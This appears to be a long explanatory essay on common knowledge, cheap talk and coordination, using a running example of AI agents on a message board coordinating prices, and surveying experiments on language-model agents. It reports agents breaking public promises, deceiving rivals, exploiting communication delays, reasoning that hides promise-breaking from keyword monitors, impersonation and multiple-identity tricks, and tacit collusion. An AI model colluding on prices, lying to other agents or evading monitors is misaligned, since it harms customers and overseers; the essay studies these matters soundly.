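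The event "all ten have read the post" is p-evident for any p up to 0.63, because whenever it happens, every reader gives it a probability of 0.63. That is above the threshold of one third, and with a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, a reader expects to gain about 4.5 by joining. The readers need no acknowledgements or second round of reading, although the post is at best mutual knowledge.

At a threshold of 0.9 the plan fails, and with a possible loss of 90, a reader expects to lose about 27. If each agent reads the post with probability 0.99, the probability that all nine others have read it rises to about 0.91, just above the threshold. The table shows how quickly coordination gets harder as the group grows. Each entry is the probability a reader assigns to all the others having read the post.

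| Probability that each agent reads the post | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A plan that tolerates absentees is much easier to carry out. If it needs only eight of the ten agents, and the payoffs are otherwise the same, an agent that has read the post needs only seven of the nine others to have read it too. If each of them has a 0.95 chance of having read it, the probability that at least seven have is about 0.99, which exceeds even the higher threshold.

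The assumption that agents miss posts independently also makes a large difference. Suppose instead that the board is down for everyone one time in twenty and that all ten agents read every post when it works. Each agent still reads a given post with probability 0.95, but any agent that has read it can now be certain that the others have too, so the agents coordinate better than they would if they missed posts independently.

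Agents may also read a plan and decline to join. If each agent reads with probability 0.99 and one reader in fifty declines, the chance that all nine others join falls from 0.91 to about 0.76, and the riskier plan fails again.

### Does joint action require common knowledge at all?

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players in a Nash equilibrium usually need less than common knowledge of the game, of one another's rationality or of their strategies. Economists had often assumed that such common knowledge was necessary.

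In the simplest case, every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Each player's choice is then a best reply to the others' choices, so the choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. The players don't need to know anything about each other's knowledge. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players, Rowena and Colin, each know what the other will do, and their choices form an equilibrium even though Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is unsure of her choice.

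Players often don't know what the others will do and have only a conjecture, a set of probabilities for the others' possible actions. If two players both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, again without common knowledge.

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem also requires a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because they have received different information. The players' conjectures must also be common knowledge, but mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality is still enough.

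Three players can know one another's conjectures about what the others will choose, and have common knowledge that all three are rational, without those conjectures forming an equilibrium. In one game, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. One of them wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a certain payment of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the choices match. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, independently of each other, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the payment. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a situation that meets both knowledge conditions, but in which Matt thinks that each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails and that their choices will match with probability three quarters. He values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The same can happen when the players also know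 that they all know the conjectures, and so on for any finite number of levels.

The theorems describe what follows once players know one another's choices or conjectures, but not how players come to know them, which was the generals' difficulty. Two shops can sometimes avoid this problem. If B has already raised its price and can't lower it until tomorrow, A can see B's choice and match it today. B risks one day's loss if A doesn't follow, but neither shop needs common knowledge, or even a message. Coordination is harder when a plan requires several agents to move before they can see what the others have done. They must then rely on their beliefs about one another, and the threshold for p applies.

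### Does anyone ever have common knowledge?

The argument about the toy boat's mast comes from *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), in which two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts show them a test boat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with a boat picked at random. Each contestant can press a button. If the new mast is taller than the test mast and both press, each wins $1,000. If it isn't taller, or only one of them presses, whoever pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and both can plainly see that it is taller than the test mast.

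Like Alice and Bob, each contestant can't rule out that the mast looks slightly shorter to the other. Lederman uses steps of 3%, about the difference in height that people can judge correctly four times out of five, and 37 such steps reduce 300 cm to below 100 cm. He concludes that people probably never have common knowledge or common belief, nor any approximation to them. He rejects the separate objection that human minds are too finite for common knowledge, because he already knows infinitely many things. For every number n above zero, for example, he knows that there are not exactly n unicorns.

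The contestants' payoffs still make pressing the button easy to justify. A contestant who is sure that the mast is taller than 100 cm needs to assign a probability of only 100/1,100, or one eleventh, to the other pressing. Even if the mast looked barely taller than 150 cm to one contestant, that contestant would think there was about a 50% chance that it looked taller than 150 cm to the other, and would be almost sure that it was taller than 100 cm. The event that the mast looks taller than 150 cm to both is therefore p-evident at one eleventh, and both can press.

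If the penalty were $9,000, the threshold would be 0.9, so an even chance would no longer be enough. A contestant who saw a mast of about 100 cm would not press. One who saw a slightly taller mast would then doubt that the other would press, and the doubt could spread upwards as it does in the electronic mail game. Immerman's reply to Lederman suggests that a gap in the range of possible heights would stop the spread.

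Lederman thinks the retreat to common p-belief concedes too much. He argues that the case for common p-belief depends on people being able to share complete certainty about something, and that a version of the mast argument shows Roman and Columba share none. The same objection applies to the ten agents on the board, because the calculation assumed that they all put the reading probability at 0.95 and were certain of one another's estimates.

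Aumann and Brandenburger treat the model of who believes what as merely a language for describing the situation, so no fact about the real world has to be common knowledge. The model can also include agents' uncertainty about one another's estimates. This complicates the calculation, but a plan with a comfortable margin can still pass. At a threshold of one third, an agent would join even if it put the reading probability at 0.89, provided it expected the others to join too. The plan that passed with 0.91 against a threshold of 0.9 has almost no room for such doubts.

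### What people do with different levels of knowledge

Experiments suggest that public information particularly affects people's willingness to act together. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) gave participants a choice between a safe option and a riskier attempt to work with a partner. In the version that Medical Xpress (2015) describes, online participants played butchers and bakers. The project consisted of four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

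The experimenters varied how the partners learned what they could earn. Under private knowledge, each partner received the information separately. Under shared knowledge, a messenger brought it to both. Under common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it. More people tried to work together under common knowledge than in either other condition.

Thomas and colleagues take this as evidence that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. The result also fits a simpler threshold explanation. A loudspeaker announcement makes the partner more likely to take the risk, and some people may take it themselves only when they have that extra confidence. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary only how public the information was while holding constant people's estimates of their partner's behaviour.

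The choice also involved little temptation to cheat. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cooperation, in which both sides gain, from altruism, in which one side bears a cost to help another. The butchers and bakers both stood to gain, so their behaviour is much weaker evidence about shops that could profit by undercutting each other than about shops in a coordination game.

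*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) examines what people infer from a public event. The paper first analyses answers from 60 people who read short stories about two characters. In one version, Edward and his neighbour Sally are watering their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally is indoors, and her roommate phones to tell her that a car has crashed and that Edward saw it. Participants rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs.

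After a public event, the average rating was 87.7 for Edward's belief about the event itself, 76.2 for a belief with two levels of "she knows that I know", 74.1 for four levels and 72.5 for six. The researchers also showed participants an 18-level sentence, too complex to follow, and asked whether such beliefs were justified no matter how many levels were added. After a public event, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew about the other.

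In a second study, 57 people watched animations of two security guards who see someone spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5% of participants endorsed the endless chain of beliefs, and 17.5% still did when neither guard saw the other and so had no reason to think the other knew. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people usually infer common knowledge correctly from public events, but sometimes infer it where it doesn't exist. They use the term broadly enough to include common p-belief, so their results don't contradict Lederman. Both samples were small, and participants judged fictional characters and didn't have to act on their judgements. Pinker also co-wrote the 2014 and 2019 papers, so the findings come largely from one group of researchers.

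The same paper recounts earlier work on hints, which found that people credit two speakers with more levels of knowledge when one of them says something awkward outright than when he strongly implies it. If this carries over to prices, a coded hint would leave two sellers less sure of each other than an open proposal would, even if both understood the hint.

People's limited reasoning may also help them coordinate. In the electronic mail game, after A's computer has sent ten messages, A needs twenty steps of reasoning to see that it should keep its price low. De Freitas and colleagues note that people struggle with more than two or three levels of "she knows that he knows". Two people who had exchanged ten messages might treat the matter as settled, and if each expected the other to do so, both would gain by acting. But someone who treats a matter as settled too early, like the participants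 who attributed common knowledge to two guards who couldn't see each other, may act alone.

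## Why would an agent believe what another agent writes?

When agent 1 posts "From noon, nobody sells below 50", the ten agents on the board may come to have common knowledge that it wrote those words. Common knowledge that nobody will sell below 50 is much harder to get, because agent 1 may be bluffing or may be wrong about what the others will do. The calculations of reading probabilities for the board were mostly based on the assumption that every agent that read the plan would keep to it. Whether a reader should assume this depends on what the writer gains if others believe the message, and on whether the reader knows who the writer is.

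### When the father lies

In the muddy children puzzle, the father's true statement removed every situation in which it would have been false. Removing situations this way fails for a false statement, because it would also remove the actual situation. Logicians therefore use another operation for statements that agents believe whether or not they are true. It keeps every situation and changes only which ones each agent considers possible. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) defines truthful and lying announcements separately, and discusses an earlier proposal in which a believed announcement could be either.

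Suppose both children are clean, but their father says that at least one of them is muddy, and they believe him. Alice sees that Bob is clean, so she concludes that she is muddy. Bob concludes the same about himself. Both answer "yes" to the first question, and both are wrong, although neither made a mistake in reasoning.

Alice can tell from Bob's "yes" that something has gone wrong, but not whether her father lied or Bob reasoned badly. If she were muddy and Bob clean, Bob would see her mud, learn nothing about himself and answer "no". His "yes" therefore doesn't fit any situation that she still considers possible.

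Some false statements become true because people believe them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, study these in a logic that allows for mistaken beliefs. Suppose that today is a busy day and B doesn't know it. If someone tells B "today is busy and you know it", the statement is false when made but becomes true once B believes it. "We are all raising our prices on Monday" can work in a similar way. Even if no agent had decided to do so when agent 1 wrote it, they all will if they all believe it and the payoffs favour matching. The logic covers only the change in beliefs, not whether the agents act on them.

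Ågotnes and colleagues also consider lies told privately to different agents. A sender with private channels can tell each rival a different story, whereas on a shared channel everyone reads the same message, and any reader who knows it is false can contradict it in front of the others.

An honest author can be wrong too. Suppose agent 1 posts that a supplier will soon raise prices, and the post is common knowledge on the board. If it is also common knowledge that such reports are right nine times in ten, the price rise is common 0.9-belief, not common knowledge.

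### How much can cheap talk convey?

A message such as "I will charge 50" takes no effort to write and binds nobody, and readers can't check it until the sender acts. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender and the reader want partly different things.

Suppose shop A knows tomorrow's demand, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. Shop B must choose a price on the same scale and does best if its price equals demand. A wants B's price to exceed demand by an amount b, because A gains customers when B charges more. Each shop's loss is the square of the difference between B's price and the price that shop wants B to charge.

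If B believed A's figure, A would add b to it. B would expect this and subtract b, which would give A a reason to add more. B therefore can't rely on an exact figure, but A can still send a vaguer message. With b = 0.12, suppose A writes "weak" if demand is below 0.26 and "strong" if it is above. B knows this rule and chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.13 after "weak" and 0.63 after "strong".

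- If demand is 0.2, A would like B to charge 0.32. This is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so A writes "weak".
- If demand is 0.3, A would like B to charge 0.42. This is closer to 0.63, so A writes "strong".
- If demand is exactly 0.26, A would like B to charge 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both prices, so A doesn't mind which word it writes.

A never gains by using the wrong word, even though it always wants B to charge more than B would like. The smaller the difference in their interests, b, the more categories A can use. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculate that the sender can use at most seven categories when b is 0.01, four when it is 0.04, three when it is 0.08 and two when it is 0.12. Each category is wider than the one below it by 4b. Once b reaches 0.25, A can convey nothing. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which B ignores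 whatever A writes, so A may as well write at random.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then put eight language models in the sender's position. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias, rather than using vague categories. On a scale from 0 (the messages conveyed nothing) to 1 (they revealed everything), the models averaged 0.82 at b = 0.12, where the theoretical maximum is 0.18. (The average leaves out one model that too often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. However, when the prompt gave the number of categories in the equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages, so at least some could follow the theory if prompted.

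A reader that knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth, so this kind of exaggeration gains the sender nothing. The readers in this experiment were statistical procedures fitted to the messages, but a rival agent that didn't know the bias would charge too much.

### Promises about one's own next move

A cannot control demand, but a promise is about something A will decide. Farrell and Rabin (1996) discuss two properties that make such a promise believable. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to do what it said once the reader believed the message. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the reader to believe it only when it is true.

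Suppose one of the two warehouse robots writes "I'm taking aisle 3". If the other robot believes this and takes aisle 4, aisle 3 is the best choice for the first robot, so the message is self-committing. If the first robot meant to take aisle 4, it would not want the other to expect it in aisle 3, because they would then meet in aisle 4. The message is therefore also self-signalling, and the other robot has good reason to believe it.

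Robert Aumann (1990) gave an example of a promise with only one of these properties.

| | B takes the risk | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the risk** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Taking the risk together and playing safe together are both Nash equilibria, and both players would prefer to take the risk together. But a player that takes the risk gains only 1 if the other does too (9 instead of 8) and loses 7 if the other doesn't (0 instead of 7). By the threshold formula, A should take the risk only if it thinks the probability that B will too is at least 7/8.

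If A writes "I will take the risk" and B believes it, B will take the risk. A then does best to keep its word, because it earns 9 by taking the risk and 8 by playing safe, so the message is self-committing. But A wants B to believe the message even if A intends to play safe, because A then earns 8 if B takes the risk and 7 if B plays safe. Since A would send the message whatever it intended to do, B learns nothing about A's intentions from it. If B thought beforehand that there was a one-half probability that A would take the risk, B should still think so, and should play safe.

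The two shops with little spare stock face the same problem. A's announcement of a high price is self-committing, because if B believes it and charges a high price, A earns more by doing the same. But the announcement is not self-signalling, because A would want B to believe it even if A planned to charge a low price. A would then earn 3 if B charged a high price and only 2 if B charged a low one. Sellers of competing goods usually gain when a rival charges more, so their announcements of high prices will rarely be self-signalling. This problem doesn't arise in the electronic mail game, where a shop that keeps its price low earns the same whatever the other shop does and so gains nothing by lying.

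If the shops have ample stock and meet only once, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and the announcement fails both tests. A shop that plans to undercut still wants its rival to believe the announcement, and any shop whose announcement is believed does better by undercutting.

| Message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking aisle 3" | Yes | Yes |
| "I will take the risk" in Aumann's game | Yes | No |
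| "I will charge high" when undercutting wins few sales | Yes | No |
| "I will charge high" when undercutting wins many sales, played once | No | No |

### People often believe the promise anyway

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's reasoning but still suspected that talk would help people reach the better outcome. Charness (1998) tested this with messages from one player to the other. After a message that signalled the risky action, players took the risk 94% of the time, compared with 35% when nobody could send messages. A partner who keeps a promise that often justifies the risk in Aumann's game, which is worth taking if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to take it too.

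The effect of messages depended heavily on whether senders wrote them before or after choosing an action. When senders chose first, and the receivers knew this, the messages made no statistically detectable difference. A sender that has already decided to play safe can only gain by lying. A sender that writes first has yet to choose its action and, if it expects the other player to believe the message, does best to keep its word.

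Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found more support for Aumann's argument in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* Without communication, their participants settled on the worse equilibrium. Communication moved them towards the better one, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to choose a particular action, as in Aumann's game. Messages could also be informative without leading players to the better outcome. Together, the two experiments suggest that people trust promises more than the theory predicts, but that a motive to lie still makes agreements more fragile.

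### Do language-model agents keep their promises?

Very short messages can help language-model agents coordinate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt, a game in which hunting the stag gives the highest payoff, but only if everyone joins in, and hunting hares is safe. Letting each agent broadcast one word first raised the cooperation rate from 0% to 96.7%. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses the same game, in which each agent gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, 3 for hunting hares whatever the others do, and nothing for hunting the stag without all the others. With these payoffs, an agent that plans to hunt hares has no reason to mislead anyone, so the result doesn't contradict Aumann.

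*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) comes closer to Aumann's example. In its stag hunt, two agents earn 5 each if both cooperate, and an agent that plays safe earns 3 if the other cooperates but only 1 if it doesn't. An agent that plays safe therefore has a motive to lie. However, cooperating is the better choice if the other agent is more than one third likely to cooperate, whereas in Aumann's game the threshold is seven eighths. Pairs of agents played this game and three others for ten rounds each, without knowing when the game would end. One-sentence messages before each round raised the rate of joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

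One of those games was the prisoner's dilemma, where the promise would fail both tests if the agents played only once. But the four models were small, and two of them switched actions in more than 90% of rounds when there were no messages. Some of the improvement may have come from breaking this habit rather than from trust in the promises.

Messages don't always increase cooperation. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents with assigned personalities played one-shot games. Cooperation in the stag hunt fell to 27% when agents with different personalities could write to each other in natural language. But natural language increased cooperation between two selfish agents, even in games where each would earn more by defecting whatever the other did.

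Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often nine models kept their promises in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model saw its own public promise and those of the other players, then said what it would do. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so in 38% of cases where a model could gain at the group's expense, and in 73% of cases where it could gain without harming the group.

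The experimenters wrote these promises, so all models faced the same temptations and were easier to compare, but the models may have broken them more readily than they would have broken promises of their own. Shi and colleagues had another model grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. Most of it showed little or no acknowledgement that the agent was breaking its word. An overseer that searched agents' reasoning for words such as "deceive" would miss many of these cases, though a model may also take its promise into account without writing about it.

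*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, let agents make their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round they wrote a private plan, then publicly announced an action, then chose what to do. One game was the diner's dilemma, a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which diners split a restaurant bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. If all order the expensive dish, each gets 2.

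In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma, but 15.3% of the time in a game where the group's reward depended on whichever member made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in that second game. This fits game theory, because a player who plans to make little effort there gains nothing when the others make more. But game theory doesn't account for Llama 4 Maverick, which broke 98.4% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. All five Llama agents earned almost 3 as a result, so a high rate of broken announcements doesn't by itself show that agents are exploiting one another.

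In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plans. The agents had chosen an action before they announced one, and Charness's human senders lost their credibility when they did the same. Some agents became more honest with experience. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the diner's dilemma, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they all truthfully announced the expensive dish, but they still ordered it and earned 2 each, as before.

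### Do language-model agents see through false promises?

Llama did badly in the diner's dilemma when it was the only agent of its kind. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, whereas GPT and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. Llama's losses were worse when it spoke last, after seeing all the other announcements. The losses persisted through all ten rounds, even though each agent saw after every round who had broken their word.

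In the stag hunt, El Mir and colleagues planted an agent that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hares. The other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after they had seen the deception, and 38% in the fifth. Catching the stag took all four agents, so any agent that still chose it earned nothing that round. In most trials, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to the stag at least once. The models that switched earned 2.42 per round, and the persistent ones earned 0.45. The agents' written reasoning mentioned the betrayal from the next round on, so at least some of those that kept cooperating had noticed it.

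Agents also respond to the public record of who did what. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran stag hunts in which software secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the transcript and in the game. As the software reversed more choices, the other agents chose the stag less often. A simple rule that counted earlier public choices predicted their behaviour fairly well. The agents weren't detecting lies, since the reversed choices were the ones that took effect.

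*Verification Required* (2026) compares cheap talk with messages that the receiver can partly or fully verify. In one pairing of models, the receiver became more suspicious as the messages became less credible. When the sender could disclose only verifiable information, it mostly stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones. Models that were good at persuading others tended to be poor at judging what they were told. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that declared their intentions managed a shared resource better as a group, but some used the declarations to mislead their neighbours.

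A seller that wants to collude therefore can't predict from theory alone how a rival agent will treat its promise. It would need to know which model the rival runs on, or watch what the rival does after a few promises.

### Who wrote the message?

In all these experiments, agents knew which player had sent each message. On an open message board, a reader may not know who wrote a post or how many authors there are. An agent can then break a promise and come back under a new name, or claim that an impostor made the promise. An outsider can also, for example, post false price announcements in the sellers' names so that the sellers stop trusting one another.

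An agent that posts under many names can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that agent 7 has agreed to a plan, then sees reports under five names on a board that it has. If the reports come from five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, the probability rises to 99.9%. If one such agent wrote all five, they count as a single report and the probability is 80%. A reader who thought both cases equally likely before seeing the reports should put it at about 85%. Promises have the same problem, because one agent using eight names can look like eight agents agreeing to a price floor.

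Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, had both problems. 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post as that agent. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, the database contained the login keys of every registered agent, and anyone who copied a key could also send messages in that agent's name.

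People could also mislead readers without stealing anything. Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's agents, an average of 88 each, or about 1.5 million in total (Fortune, 2026). The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some people appeared to be posing as AI. An agent that read a hundred posts in favour of a plan could not tell whether they came from a hundred agents, one owner's bots, or a person typing them.

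If agent 1 digitally signs its posts with a private key that nobody else has, readers can verify that the same author wrote them all and track whether that author keeps its promises. But a signature doesn't show whether the author is telling the truth, and a person who runs 88 agents can give each one its own key.

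## Do language-model agents reason about what other agents know?

Even if agent 1's post is signed, truthful and visible to everyone, each reader has to work out what the other readers will conclude from it, just as Alice could learn from Bob's "no" only by following his reasoning. Language models can do some of this reasoning, but they make many more mistakes when several layers of belief differ from one another. They often make matching choices anyway, because similar models tend to pick the same option.

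### How deep does the reasoning have to go?

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs to others theory of mind, and they classify those beliefs by how many layers they have. "Amy thinks the cake is in the crate" is a first-order belief, and "Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the crate" is a second-order one.

Game theorists count steps of strategic reasoning. In a level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. The usual test is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) calculates that if level-0 players average 50, level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22, and level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. In the only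 Nash equilibrium everyone chooses 0, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that people often guess higher.

A player who guesses 22 may be able to reason further, since even someone who could reason forever should guess 22 if she expects everybody else to guess 33. The higher levels are also hard to tell apart, because a level-9 player guesses 1.3 and a level-10 player guesses 0.9. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests four language models with games that separate the levels up to level 10.

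Stopping their reasoning early can help level-k players coordinate, as it may help people in the electronic mail game. Suppose the loss in that game is greater than the gain, and a level-0 shop raises its price whenever it knows that the day is busy. A level-2 shop then keeps its price low if its computer has sent only one message, and raises it after two or more. Two such shops that have exchanged ten messages will both raise their prices, although perfect reasoners never would. The result depends on how level-0 shops behave. If they toss a coin instead, a level-1 shop keeps its price low, and so do shops at every higher level.

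An agent that recognises an event as public can answer a question about what others believe about it in one step, however many levels of belief the question involves. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four saw someone move the cake, and know that the others saw it too, the answer is where it went. Agents need much more careful reasoning when each has seen different things.

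### How well do models track nested beliefs?

Many tests of higher-order theory of mind contain the shortcut in the cake story. You et al. measure a question's real depth by counting the separate events needed to settle its layers. Suppose A and B both read a post that sets a price floor of 50, and each later sees an edit that raises it to 55 without knowing that the other has seen it. A now believes the floor is 55 but thinks B still believes it is 50. The edit settles A's belief, and the original post settles what A thinks B believes, so the question has a real depth of two.

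In the 2023 benchmark Hi-ToM, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions had a real depth of four. A well-known test by Street et al. has the same weakness. They reported that language models matched adults on higher-order questions, but You et al. found no question in the test with a real depth above three.

Their own benchmark, HOPTOM, contains 200 stories and 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event. Some characters watch in secret, arrive late, lie or misread what they see. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models replied without first writing out their reasoning.

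| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

With extended thinking, the four models correctly answered an average of 60.5% of fourth-order questions and 57.9% of fifth-order questions. In a small pilot with three stories, people got about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right, though they couldn't look back at the text.

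You et al. tested two smaller models and found that 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong fourth-order answers, and 50% of Qwen3-32B's, were answers to a shallower version of the question. Asked what A thinks B thinks C thinks, for example, a model may reply with what A thinks B thinks. An agent that made this mistake about a plan on a board could easily overestimate how many others shared the plan.

Accuracy improved when the models only had to record who had seen each event and a short program computed the answer from those records. With thinking on, this method reached 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. An agent that can run code could keep similar records for a message board, provided the board shows who has read what.

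### Do models reason or recognise the puzzle?

A model may solve the muddy children puzzle because the puzzle was in its training data. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces it through two centuries of logical and literary publications. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) therefore changed both the puzzle's story and its logic in *Beyond Memorization*.

They wrote four new stories, including one about gymnasts who know which of the others have reached a final but not whether they themselves have. In half of the 1,400 puzzles, each of the ten characters could see all the others, as in the original puzzle. In the rest, each could see only a random selection of the others. The model played one character and had to answer in the first round in which that character could work out its own status.

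Gabay and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to cases where the right answer was "yes" and cases where it was "no". Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Familiar story, all visible | New story, all visible | Familiar story, partial views | New story, partial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
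| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The new stories made little difference when everyone could see everyone else, so these models weren't just repeating text about mud. But they may have recognised the puzzle's structure and applied a known rule. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children learn their status in round k − q + 1. This rule fails when some children can't see all the others, because the meaning of a "no" then depends on what the speaker can see.

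Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match patterns and have limited ability to reason about knowledge. Their results could also have a milder explanation, because puzzles with partial views also require more computation. GPT-5 scored better on the new stories, which suggests that a familiar story can even mislead a model. The four models date from 2025. Gabay and colleagues left several others out of the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, which got only 46% right on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, perhaps because the prompt asked for the answer before any explanation.

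The same doubt applies to level-k tests. A model that guesses 22 in the beauty contest may have reasoned two steps, or may have learned from its training text that 22 is a common guess. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* proposes that a language model settles on a level by recognising the kind of game rather than by reasoning from the game's details. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) notes that recent tests look for strategic reasoning in language models without isolating the mechanism that produces it.

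### Can groups of agents reach agreement?

Even when every message reaches everyone, agents can fail to settle on one option. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own random number and had no reason to care which number won. In each of up to 50 rounds, every agent sent the whole group a proposal and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop.

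With no saboteurs present, the agents agreed on one of the starting numbers in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed groups ran out of time. Merely mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, and real saboteurs lowered it further.

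The agents could have finished after one broadcast if they had all followed the same rule, such as "take the lowest starting number", and had known that the others would too. Their instructions were only to look at what most agents were proposing and help the group agree, which fits many rules. So they probably lacked common knowledge of a strategy, although both models were small and stronger ones may do better.

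*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports this explanation. In theory, agents that can all hear one another can agree whenever fewer than a third of them are faulty, but language-model agents sometimes failed to agree even well within that limit. Adding a classical filter restored agreement. The filter is a fixed rule that makes each agent discard outlying values before updating its own.

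Late messages also give an agent more time to profit before its partner can respond. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) found that agents playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma began to exploit slower responses as the delay increased, without being told to.

### When similarity replaces reasoning

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) left open whether generative agents coordinate through common knowledge or something weaker. Later experiments show that agents can match one another's choices with much less than common knowledge, but they don't rule out that the most capable models also use common knowledge when they have it.

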